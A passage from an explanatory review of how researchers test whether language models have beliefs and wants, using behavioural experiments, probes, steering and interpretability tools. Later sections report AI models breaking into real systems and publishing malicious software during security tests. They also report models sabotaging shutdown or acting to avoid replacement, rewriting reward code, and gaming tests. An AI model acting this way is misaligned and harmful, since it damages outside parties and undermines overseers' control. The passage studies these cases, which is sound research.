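When the bet was fixed, the language model usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose a new bet each round, it played about 16 rounds. Playing longer is enough to cause more bankruptcies on a machine where the player loses money on average. The experiment therefore shows that the problem lies in the choice after a loss, but not what causes it. The language model might be trying to win its money back, but it might also treat smaller bets as safe, or continue a list of bets because the prompt already contains one. A fitted model with a separate term for each tendency could compare these explanations, since only the first implies raising the bet after losing.

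Some of the behaviour also came from the prompts. Half of them said that the machine might have a hidden pattern, and Schulz and Scheuber note that the reasoning Lee and colleagues classed as an illusion of control was most common with those prompts. The games with matched limits, run on three language models, used every optional instruction at once, including the hint about a hidden pattern and an instruction to set a target. Telling the language models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that showed a gap. Such an instruction should reduce a gap caused by misunderstanding the task more than one caused by a compulsion.

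Lee and colleagues tested one form of imitation by adding an example game in which the player kept raising the bets. Bankruptcies rose in only one of six combinations of language model and betting rule. This makes copying from the prompt an unlikely explanation, but the models could still be imitating the many stories about gamblers in their training data, since the prompt begins by placing them in a casino. Nobody has yet asked other language models to forecast what a person in these games would do.

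The study also perturbed two open-weight language models. The researchers subtracted the average activations in rounds with unusually cautious bets from the average in rounds with unusually bold ones. Adding this difference to a model's activations raised the share of its balance that it bet, and removing it lowered the share by 4 to 5 percentage points. Random changes of the same size had no comparable effect. The prompt stayed the same, so extrapolation from the prompt cannot explain the change. However, the researchers found a way to control the size of a bet, which could work the same way whether or not the system wants to recover its losses.

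### Rewards with and without control

Only two of the audited studies induced a state in a language model through the consequences of its actions alone. In one, researchers trained models on tasks whose reward the models could get without doing the task, and the models later sometimes rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. The other, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), adapts the learned-helplessness experiments on dogs.

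Schulz adapted an experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them. Schulz replaced the dogs with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, and the shocks with rewards in a text game. In the game, the player answers A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually got a reward for answering B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Schulz then cleared the context and measured how fast each copy learned a new task. The copies that had control over their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs.

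But control had also changed what the copies practised. Those with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins did so in 634. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote all the answers in advance, so that both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's came at random. Both then learned a task in a new format, with three options and three answers in a row. The copy whose rewards had followed its answers again learned faster, this time in all 16 pairs, with an average lead of 8.7 percentage points over the early part of training.

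This design avoids most of the problems with the anxiety study. No text mentioned helplessness, the copies began with identical weights, and human writing gives a forecaster little reason to expect a particular learning speed. But the result does not look much like helplessness. Dogs without control did worse than dogs that had received no shocks. In the first experiment, copies without control learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards (0.56 points faster, with an interval that includes zero), while copies with control learned 3.8 points faster. This agrees with Maier and Seligman's revised theory that the animal with control is the one that learns something important. However, in their theory the animal learns to suppress a response to stress, and the copies had no such response.

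A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that rewards that always follow the same answers push the weights in a consistent direction, while random rewards push them in different directions and partly cancel out. Schulz leaves open whether consistent training would give the same advantage without rewards. It might, judging by the first experiment, where untrained copies that only learned to reproduce the answers of the copies with control, without the individual rewards, gained 3.35 of the 3.8 points.

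To show that the copies with control have a belief about control and don't just learn faster, a researcher would need evidence that they also expect their answers to matter in a new game. For example, the copies could be asked to predict when a reward will come, or be given the option to give up some reward for the chance to choose. Adding a copy that is only told about this history would help test the extrapolation explanation, but a language model this small might be unable to use any description of its history. For states produced by rewards, Schulz and Scheuber suggest running the same procedure on a network that has never learned from language and so has no characters to imitate.

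## Looking for beliefs and goals inside the network

Smolin and Wilder's language models gave matching odds, bets and decisions. Those answers could have come from one internal estimate or from separate readings of the same text. To find out which, researchers can record every number a network computes, change some of them and rerun it from the same starting point.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives another reason to look inside the network. Economists find out what people believe by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

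### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activity. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. They run it on many labelled statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and record the activations at one layer after the last word. They then train the probe to predict each label from the activations alone, without seeing the sentence. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation, h, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

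score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The list of weights is called a direction because it defines a line through the space of possible activations. If the score also separates true from false statements that were left out of training, the activity contains information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in those statements.

That doesn't show that the network uses the information. A passenger can tell roughly how fast a car is going from the pitch of its engine, but muffling the engine wouldn't slow the car down. One way to test for use is to intervene by *steering*, in which researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations while the network is running and observe the effect on its output. Lee and colleagues used steering to make a language model bet more boldly.

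The direction that a probe finds is usually not the best one to steer along. Suppose one activation is higher for true statements and also rises with formality, while a second rises only with formality. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels out formality. But true and false statements differ, on average, only in the first activation. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore also lower the second activation and disturb whatever the network does with formality.

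Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from ones that make this kind of correction to the plain difference between the averages. They used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and set the strength of steering so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, language model and concept. If steering along a probe's direction does nothing, the researcher may therefore have chosen the wrong direction for steering.

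### Truth probes and four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, summarise them roughly like this:

- *Accuracy*: the state is generally right where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the states fit together, so a system that represents a statement as true represents its negation as false.
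- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state does this job in every subject, from geography to whether anyone is watching a test file.
- *Use*: the state helps to produce what the system does.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. None of the conditions explicitly requires the state to change with new evidence, but the definition of belief used here does.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on affirmative statements and got good results, but Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes failed on negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues later found two directions related to truth, which may explain the failure. One separates true from false statements of every kind, while the other swaps the true and false sides when the sentence contains a "not". The table gives each direction an invented strength.

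| Statement | General signal | Polarity-sensitive signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Training a probe on only the first two kinds of statement doesn't push it to separate the two signals. If it adds them, it classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. In this example, the polarity-sensitive signal tracks whether Paris and France are associated, which is useful for predicting text but isn't a belief about where Paris is. The early probes therefore failed on coherence, and also on accuracy when statements were negated. The general signal does better on both.

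Marks and Tegmark (2024) found evidence for the other two conditions. In sufficiently large language models, the truth directions they identified carried over from one set of statements to another, and by intervening in a network they could make it treat a true statement as false or the reverse. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence for use unclear.

More recent results cast doubt on uniformity in a new way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports steering a language model along a direction that, in simple contexts, pushes it towards answering "yes" to factual questions. Steering had a similar effect with no conversation and after a full one when the questions were about consciousness, but opposite effects in those two conditions when they were about chakras. The direction predicted the model's upcoming answer,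 so it may have more to do with saying "yes" than with truth. Even so, a researcher who tested it only on isolated questions would have been wrong about what it does in a long conversation.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one language model to another, using a map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance, but transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be something any competent network computes from the text, such as how plausible a statement sounds. That would be a poor guide to what a particular model believes.

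Another of their experiments bears on whether the language model uses this representation. They asked it each trivia question several times and looked at the wrong answers. They classed an error as unstable if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and as stable if it did so in at least four. Steering towards "unknown" made the model say "I don't know" 18 to 44 percentage points more often on the unstable errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on the stable ones. The steering may have added to existing doubt. But it could have produced the same result just by making the words "I don't know" more likely, since an answer with a low probability is easier to displace.

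It is also hard to know what to call the thing a probe has found. Friedman and Duede point out that labels such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same statements as "true". Research on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello shows that the choice of labels matters. Researchers first labelled the squares as black or white and needed a complicated probe to read them. When others labelled the pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, a simple probe was enough.

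### Letting a fitted model guide the search

Researchers choose the labels used to train a truth probe. A fitted model of behaviour can instead supply a label for each trial, using a number that has already helped to predict choices. Brain-imaging researchers do this when they fit a value learner to a participant's choices, calculate the prediction error on each trial, and look for places in the brain where activity rises and falls with it. In a language model, researchers can also alter the matching activity and see whether choices change as the theory predicts.

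Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, carried out all these steps with Llama 3 70B. Llama played a simplified two-step task in which going left or right led to one of two places and earned nothing, and a second choice there earned a reward. The researchers fitted Q-learning, which extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule to choices that pay off later. Its prediction error is:

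δ = r + γ × (best value available next) − (value of the choice just made)

Here γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count. Suppose Llama values going left at 5, goes left, receives no reward, and reaches a state where the best option is worth 8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, so the value of going left rises even without an immediate reward. With γ at 0, the error is −5 and the value falls.

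Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than the same theory with γ fixed at 0, by a factor of about four per run over 100 runs. A theory on which Llama repeats earlier choices did worse than guessing, but this isn't decisive evidence against repetition because the researchers did not fit the strength of the tendency to repeat. A fitted version could never do worse than guessing, since setting the strength to zero makes it the same as guessing. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

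They then looked for the prediction error in Llama's activity. Each layer has 8,192 activations per token, and a single concept is often spread over many of them, so the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that redescribes the activity as a combination of a few features at a time. One feature, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted model's prediction error. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the block's lowest-correlation feature to zero did not make the choices less like Q-learning.

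This is much better evidence than a correlation, though the comparison feature may have been hardly active. Worse performance is also not a very specific prediction, since damaging a network in many places would produce it. A more specific test would increase the feature's activation after a disappointing outcome and check whether Llama goes back to that choice, as the equation implies.

The signal is weak evidence that Llama wants anything. In another of their tasks, Llama read a random walk through a network of connected items, with no rewards, and predicted the next item. One feature correlated at 0.60 with the prediction errors of a learner that was learning how the items were connected. Switching that feature off cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, when the best possible accuracy was about 25%. Signals of this kind therefore also appear without rewards, so they are better evidence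 that Llama revises its expectations in response to new information, which is part of having a belief.

Later studies show that intervention can help distinguish information that affects a model's output from information that can merely be read from its activity. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure more than another (as in "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her"). In vectors extracted from language models, they could read both the verb's bias and an error signal of the kind that could drive learning. Editing the bias changed which structures the models later preferred, but the error signal did not affect later output. The two would have looked equally important from reading the vectors alone.

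In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report finding "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether a language model will get a problem right, and "dopamine neurons", which track how its chance of success changes as it reasons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while recall of facts, which they tested for one layer, barely changed. Setting a random 1% of neurons to zero made hardly any difference to maths accuracy.

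The drop in mathematical performance is dramatic, but it isn't really what a theory of value predicts. A system that had lost track of its chance of success should give up too early or persist with a failing approach, but it needn't lose the ability to do mathematics. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that simply have very large activity. The experiments have not established everything that the names borrowed from neuroscience imply.

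### A direction that controls choices

The best evidence for something like a want comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They let language models choose which of two tasks to complete and fitted utilities to the choices, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. They then trained a probe to predict each task's utility from the activity the task produced inside the model. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for new tasks, and at 0.83 for tasks on a topic left out of training. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes the content of text did less well, so topic and wording probably don't explain the whole result.

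The researchers next added the probe's direction to the activity for the words of one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. This moved Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 1% at one extreme to about 99% at the other. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The prompt's text stayed the same, so extrapolation from it can't account for the change.

The direction's scores also changed with Gemma's preferences. When the prompt included "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese scored higher, and across many such instructions the scores closely followed the changes in Gemma's choices (a correlation of 0.95). Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones when Gemma played its usual assistant, and the order reversed when it was told to play an evil character. The content-only probe's order didn't reverse, although it received the same prompts.

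These results go well beyond the fitted utilities that failed to make language models write better essays. But they don't yet show a want, because Gilg and colleagues measured which task Gemma chose, not how hard it worked. If the direction carries a want, adding it to a task Gemma has already started should improve the work, and that experiment would be easy to run. It's also unclear whose want it would be, because the direction worked for whichever character Gemma was playing, and the researchers found no clear sign of preferences that all the characters shared.

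The direction also separated true from false statements in Gemma, by about 1.9 standard deviations, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. It may represent something like general approval. If so, a truth probe trained on true and false statements might partly pick up approval too.

### An agent in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural test with probes in a single task. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model, received a grid of walls and open squares as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

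The agent's moves lay on a shortest path 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no reliable difference, so the agent wasn't just following a habit such as drifting to the right. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on the way.

Keys also distracted the agent. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, part of its behaviour was extrapolation, even in a task where it was plainly heading for the goal.

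The researchers trained a probe to predict what each square contained, to find out what the agent represented. It was right about 70% of the time and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On one grid size, a probe that took a simple weighted sum was 39.1% accurate, compared with 75.7% for a more flexible probe. Results from flexible probes need more caution, because the probe may be computing part of the map itself.

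Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the agent's mistakes would have been right on the map they had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from the lack of a goal. This is a good way to tell a false belief from a missing goal, and it is fairer to the agent than a success score. But any map with the goal a square or two out of place will make some wrong moves look right, and they don't report how many a randomly blurred map would make look right. Conversely, 61 to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the agent evidently had information about the grid that the probe missed.

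A second set of probes predicted the agent's upcoming moves. The best of these predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned in writing and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Predicting five moves in a row was much harder (7.3% before reasoning), though guessing would almost never succeed. The map became harder to read after reasoning, perhaps because the agent no longer needed it once it had settled on a move.

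The interventions were less successful. The researchers used *activation patching*, copying activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but that is close to giving the agent the other grid or the other answer. The researchers therefore found good evidence of goal-directed behaviour and readable information about where the goal was, but not the state that connects the two. The goal came from the prompt, as in the tests of effort by Everitt and colleagues.

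### Believing something or only accepting it

An engineer deciding how thick to make a bridge's cables may assume the bridge is fully loaded without believing it ever will be. Philosophers, following Michael Bratman, call this *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on for some purpose. The coding agent that writes "nobody will check" might likewise be adopting a working assumption.

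Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. Like a belief, an accepted claim influences what a system does, can be relevant to many subjects and has to fit reasonably well with the other claims it accepts, so acceptance could meet much the same conditions as belief. The difference between them is in how they change.

| Change | If the agent believes nobody will check | If it only accepts this |
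|---|---|---|
| It finds a log showing that a reviewer reads test files | Gives it up | May keep it while it is useful |
| Being caught would now be much more costly | Keeps it, though it may act more carefully | May drop it |
| It gets a different job in the same conversation | Still relies on it | May not |

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour across many contexts. They give an example from neuroscience, where researchers had applied electric fields to the whole body of certain electric fish to study how the fish process signals. It became clear that prey produce narrow, local signals only when somebody watched the fish hunt. Studying how the fish handle those signals then uncovered a filtering mechanism that nobody had known to look for. Friedman and Duede also leave open whether language models have beliefs at all. In one study they recommend, by Geng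 and colleagues, language models argued about or read up on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics. The models' stated views and their choices, for instance between disposable and reusable utensils, both shifted as the conversation grew longer.

They are right about the probes described so far, which were trained on labels that did not distinguish belief from acceptance. Their argument also helps explain why the small language models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested changed their stated probabilities when only the stakes changed, since acceptance depends on the stakes.

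Behavioural evidence is limited because conflicting accounts can fit all of it, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out. Looking inside the network can follow a study of behaviour and build on it. Demircan and colleagues started from choices, then used the theory that fitted them to decide what to look for there.

Interventions can also test whether one estimate lies behind all of a language model's answers, which varying the context cannot. In the example of the patient who may have kidney disease, suppose a researcher finds activity that tracks Smolin and Wilder's hidden number, z, and raises it without changing the patient's profile. If the answers share one estimate, the stated probability, the bets and the screening decision should change together, each by the amount that its fitted threshold implies. If the model reaches each answer separately, some should not change. The researcher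 could then change only the stakes and measure the same activity again. The activity should stay the same if it represents a belief about the patient, but it may change if it represents an assumption adopted for the occasion.

A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because steering can push activity into states that the network never reaches by itself. It may therefore show what someone can make a language model do rather than how it normally decides. The evidence is stronger if the effect has the right size as well as direction, and if it persists when the subject changes and over a long conversation.

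Internal evidence can also be hard to interpret even when it's clear. Friedman and Duede discuss a case in which Claude had chosen the last word of a rhyming couplet, but another possible rhyme kept influencing the line. The philosopher Williams counts this against calling the state an intention, because an intention is supposed to settle what to do. Friedman and Duede reply that people with a firm plan often keep a backup. Both readings fit the same activity, but blocking the first word and checking whether the line had left room for the second could help decide between them.

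### Translating activity into text

All these methods require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Some newer tools try to avoid that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a pattern of activity in ordinary English, and the other has to rebuild the activity from that description. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported this finding with other methods.

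This comes closer than any probe to the running record of attitudes that Chalmers proposed. But the training directly rewards a description only for allowing the second copy to rebuild the activity, not for being faithful or even readable. The describer is also a language model, so the extrapolation explanation applies to it too. It may write what an AI system in that situation could plausibly be thinking. When it writes that Claude believes it is being tested, someone still has to check whether the state responds to evidence and guides what Claude does.

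Other tools read single concepts from the middle layers. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version of one of these tools. It picks out the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Developers have lowered their ambitions for understanding whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards safety work that could pay off within about 18 months. One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer language models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch less. Lindsey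 writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect the activations directly. The team has also put much of its recent effort into investigating unwanted behaviour by Claude, where the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

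## Applying the method to reports of misbehaving AI systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its language models had broken into real outside computer systems during security tests. The tests were meant to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, which it had based on the models' written reasoning, because it concluded that this evidence could not support such strong claims about what the models believed.

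The September assessment covers four incidents, three of them in depth. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

### Mistaken, reckless or repeating itself

Perhaps Mythos 5 did believe that the setting was simulated, or perhaps it pursued its task whether or not the setting was real. A simple implemented model covers both explanations. Let V be the value of finishing the task, p the probability the system gives to its targets being real, and H how much harm to a real target counts. The system carries on if:

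V > p × H

The table compares two imaginary systems for which V starts at 1. The mistaken one puts p at 1% and cares a lot about harm (H = 10). The reckless one puts p at 60% and cares little about it (H = 1.05). A third system just continues what it was doing.

| Change | Mistaken | Reckless | Repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 is below 1: carries on | 0.63 is below 1: carries on | Carries on |
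| Clues that the targets are real raise p to 20% or 90% | 2.00 is above 1: stops | 0.95 is below 1: carries on | Carries on |
| Certainty that the targets are real | 10 is above 1: stops | 1.05 is above 1: stops | Carries on |
| The task is worth half as much | 0.10 is below 0.5: carries on | 0.63 is above 0.5: stops | Carries on |

Anthropic's researchers tested the second and third rows by editing the transcript and letting Mythos 5 continue from there. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, clues that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs whichever clues it saw. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated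 alternative.

These results look like the reckless column, and they are evidence against the idea that the system would pursue the task even when certain of doing harm. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it held a mistaken belief, because the clues may not have changed that belief much. The 88% includes every run that mentioned the possibility, however unlikely the system thought it was. When the researchers asked the system whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging this rose only from 10% to 17% with the clues, and the error bars were wide. The mistaken system would also carry on if p rose from 1% to 5%. A better test would strengthen the evidence in steps, ask the system for a probability at each step, and fit H to its choices.

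Repetition also seems to have contributed. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when placed immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when three of the system's own turns separated the two. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, but if those turns came from the original transcript, the edited text showed a system ignoring a reminder three times, and the extrapolation explanation predicts that it would do so again. Filling the gap with unrelated turns would help separate the effect of past actions from the effect of distance.

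Nobody made the task less valuable to Mythos 5. The nearest test involved an unreleased research model whose assigned target shut down partway through the task. Anthropic changed the instructions so that this model could end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns in every run that started when the target disappeared, and within ten turns in 40% of runs that started while it was working out whether the internet was real. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was somewhat hesitant to attack real systems. But the model might have left only because its task had become impossible. Offering the same exit with a plainly simulated target would test this.

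### Whether the reasoning was biased

Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 read the evidence in a biased way. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. That gap alone doesn't show bias, because the copies lacked the instructions describing a simulation. Someone who starts out 99% sure that the setting is simulated, and sees a clue four times as likely in a real setting, should still be 96% sure. But after five such independent clues, they should be 91% sure that the setting is real.

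Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask about real-world effects, it acknowledged them up to 88% of the time shortly after it chose its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm in a note described as private (27% versus 13%). A report of a belief about the outside world shouldn't depend on who will read it. The tools that translate internal activity into text sometimes indicated that the setting was real when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was simulated, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because these tools can produce false descriptions.

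A different belief seems to explain the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for a fictional target with a similar name. The model usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to test the company's systems. The researchers also edited the model's transcript.

| Added to the transcript | Runs in which it still accessed the company's systems |
|---|---|
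| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected if Opus 4.7 already believed this. Notices about permission had a large effect, but they were also prohibitions, and a system can obey a prohibition without revising a belief. Evidence that the company had never heard of the exercise, without an order to stop, would test the belief more directly.

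### Resistance to shutdown

A dispute in 2025 raised similar questions about what models want. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown. They might have wanted to survive, or they might have been trying to finish the problems.

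Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, so even a run where the model stopped to save its answers counted as a failure.

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
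| The same, plus a warning that Gemini will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the problems | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions. The final row is the most informative. Shutdown still ends the system's operation but no longer costs it the task, so a want to survive predicts resistance and a want to finish doesn't. A weak want to survive could still exist, since a system that always obeys gives it no chance to show.

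Researchers at Palisade replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they too attributed most of the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks. Their clearer instructions had reduced the sabotage, but it continued in some language models. The Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording also worked less well in the team's version of the experiment, so small differences in phrasing evidently matter.

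A system may also ignore a stop request because it suspects the request is fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of coding work and let seven language models check a signature before responding. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the tasks. Without the signature system, the failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. Models sometimes failed to stop even after confirming that the request was genuine.

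One of their six messages worked much like outcome devaluation, because it said the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. It didn't explicitly tell the model to stop, yet it produced the fewest failures in all three sets of tasks. On records of real developers' work, the failure rate was 0.3%, against 2.7% for a direct request to stop. We would expect this if the model wanted to finish useful work, but a want to survive gives no reason to expect it. The pattern is less clear without signatures, when an emergency halt from a human overseer produced the fewest failures.

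*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by a desire to finish the task. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. Fifteen language models acted to avoid being shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained in 26% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the threat from deletion to restriction reduced the share of runs in which the agent blocked the outcome the person needed from 24% to 12%. Of eight such changes, only this one reduced cases in which agents cited their own fate, while four others reduced cases in which they cited the task.

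Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what an agent does and make no claim about its intentions. That caution is sensible, because fiction contains many machines that plead against deletion. The extrapolation explanation would therefore predict both the behaviour and the stated reason for it. Asking other language models to forecast the effect of each change, as Schulz and Scheuber did for anxiety scores, would show how much of the behaviour such stories could explain.

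### What ape-language research got wrong

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) say they think research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is repeating the mistakes of attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often her signs would fit a scene by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting his signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and repeatedly asked for an orange. He could have produced it without understanding grammar, by signing until food arrived.

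They cite as a misleading anecdote the report that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Accounts of the episode often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. They also criticise studies for lacking controls. A language model instructed both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, but it might waver just as much if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If so, the wavering is not evidence that the model wants to survive. They also object that studies rarely specify what would count as scheming, and that they describe results in terms of beliefs and wants without establishing that the models have either.

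A safety researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers agreed that claims about how *likely* a behaviour is need controls. But a single violation is enough to disprove a developer's promise that a system always follows its rules. The researcher also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants. The researcher replied that users deal with the character, so what the character believes and wants matters to them.

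Other safety researchers think it does not matter whether a system has a survival drive. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system that works this out anew in each conversation may be about as dangerous as one with a lasting desire to survive. Their opponents answer that developers can control the behaviour if a sentence in the instructions removes it, and that goals that persist regardless of instructions are much more worrying. Summerfield and colleagues similarly accept that the ability to scheme alone creates a risk, but a smaller one, because a fully compliant system does what people tell it.

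Investigators can count harmful acts without knowing what caused them, and Claude's intrusions were a problem for the outsiders whose systems it entered, whatever the cause. But choosing a remedy is harder without an explanation. A notice forbidding access stopped most of Opus 4.7's intrusions, whereas clues that Mythos 5's target was real did not restrain it.

### Several motives for the same training record

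Knowing how developers trained a system isn't enough to establish what it wants either. Some safety researchers reason from what they call *behavioral selection*, the idea that training strengthens whatever internal tendencies lead to rewarded actions, regardless of motive. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, it would earn that reward equally well with any of at least three kinds of motive.

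| Motive | Why it passes the tests | Response to a credible offer of high reward for openly bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward | Passing earns reward | Accepts, even if developers will then retrain it |
| Has a long-term goal that it can pursue only once in use | Doing well keeps its present tendencies in place | Declines, to avoid detection |
| Has many narrow habits or drives | Each one earned reward on some kind of task | Depends on which habit the offer triggers |

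If some tests are faulty, an agent that does what its developers intended will fail tests that an agent gaming them will pass, so the intended motive may get slightly less reward. Training does not necessarily produce the motive that gets the most reward, because the agent may never try gaming the tests, and tendencies learned from human text also influence the result.

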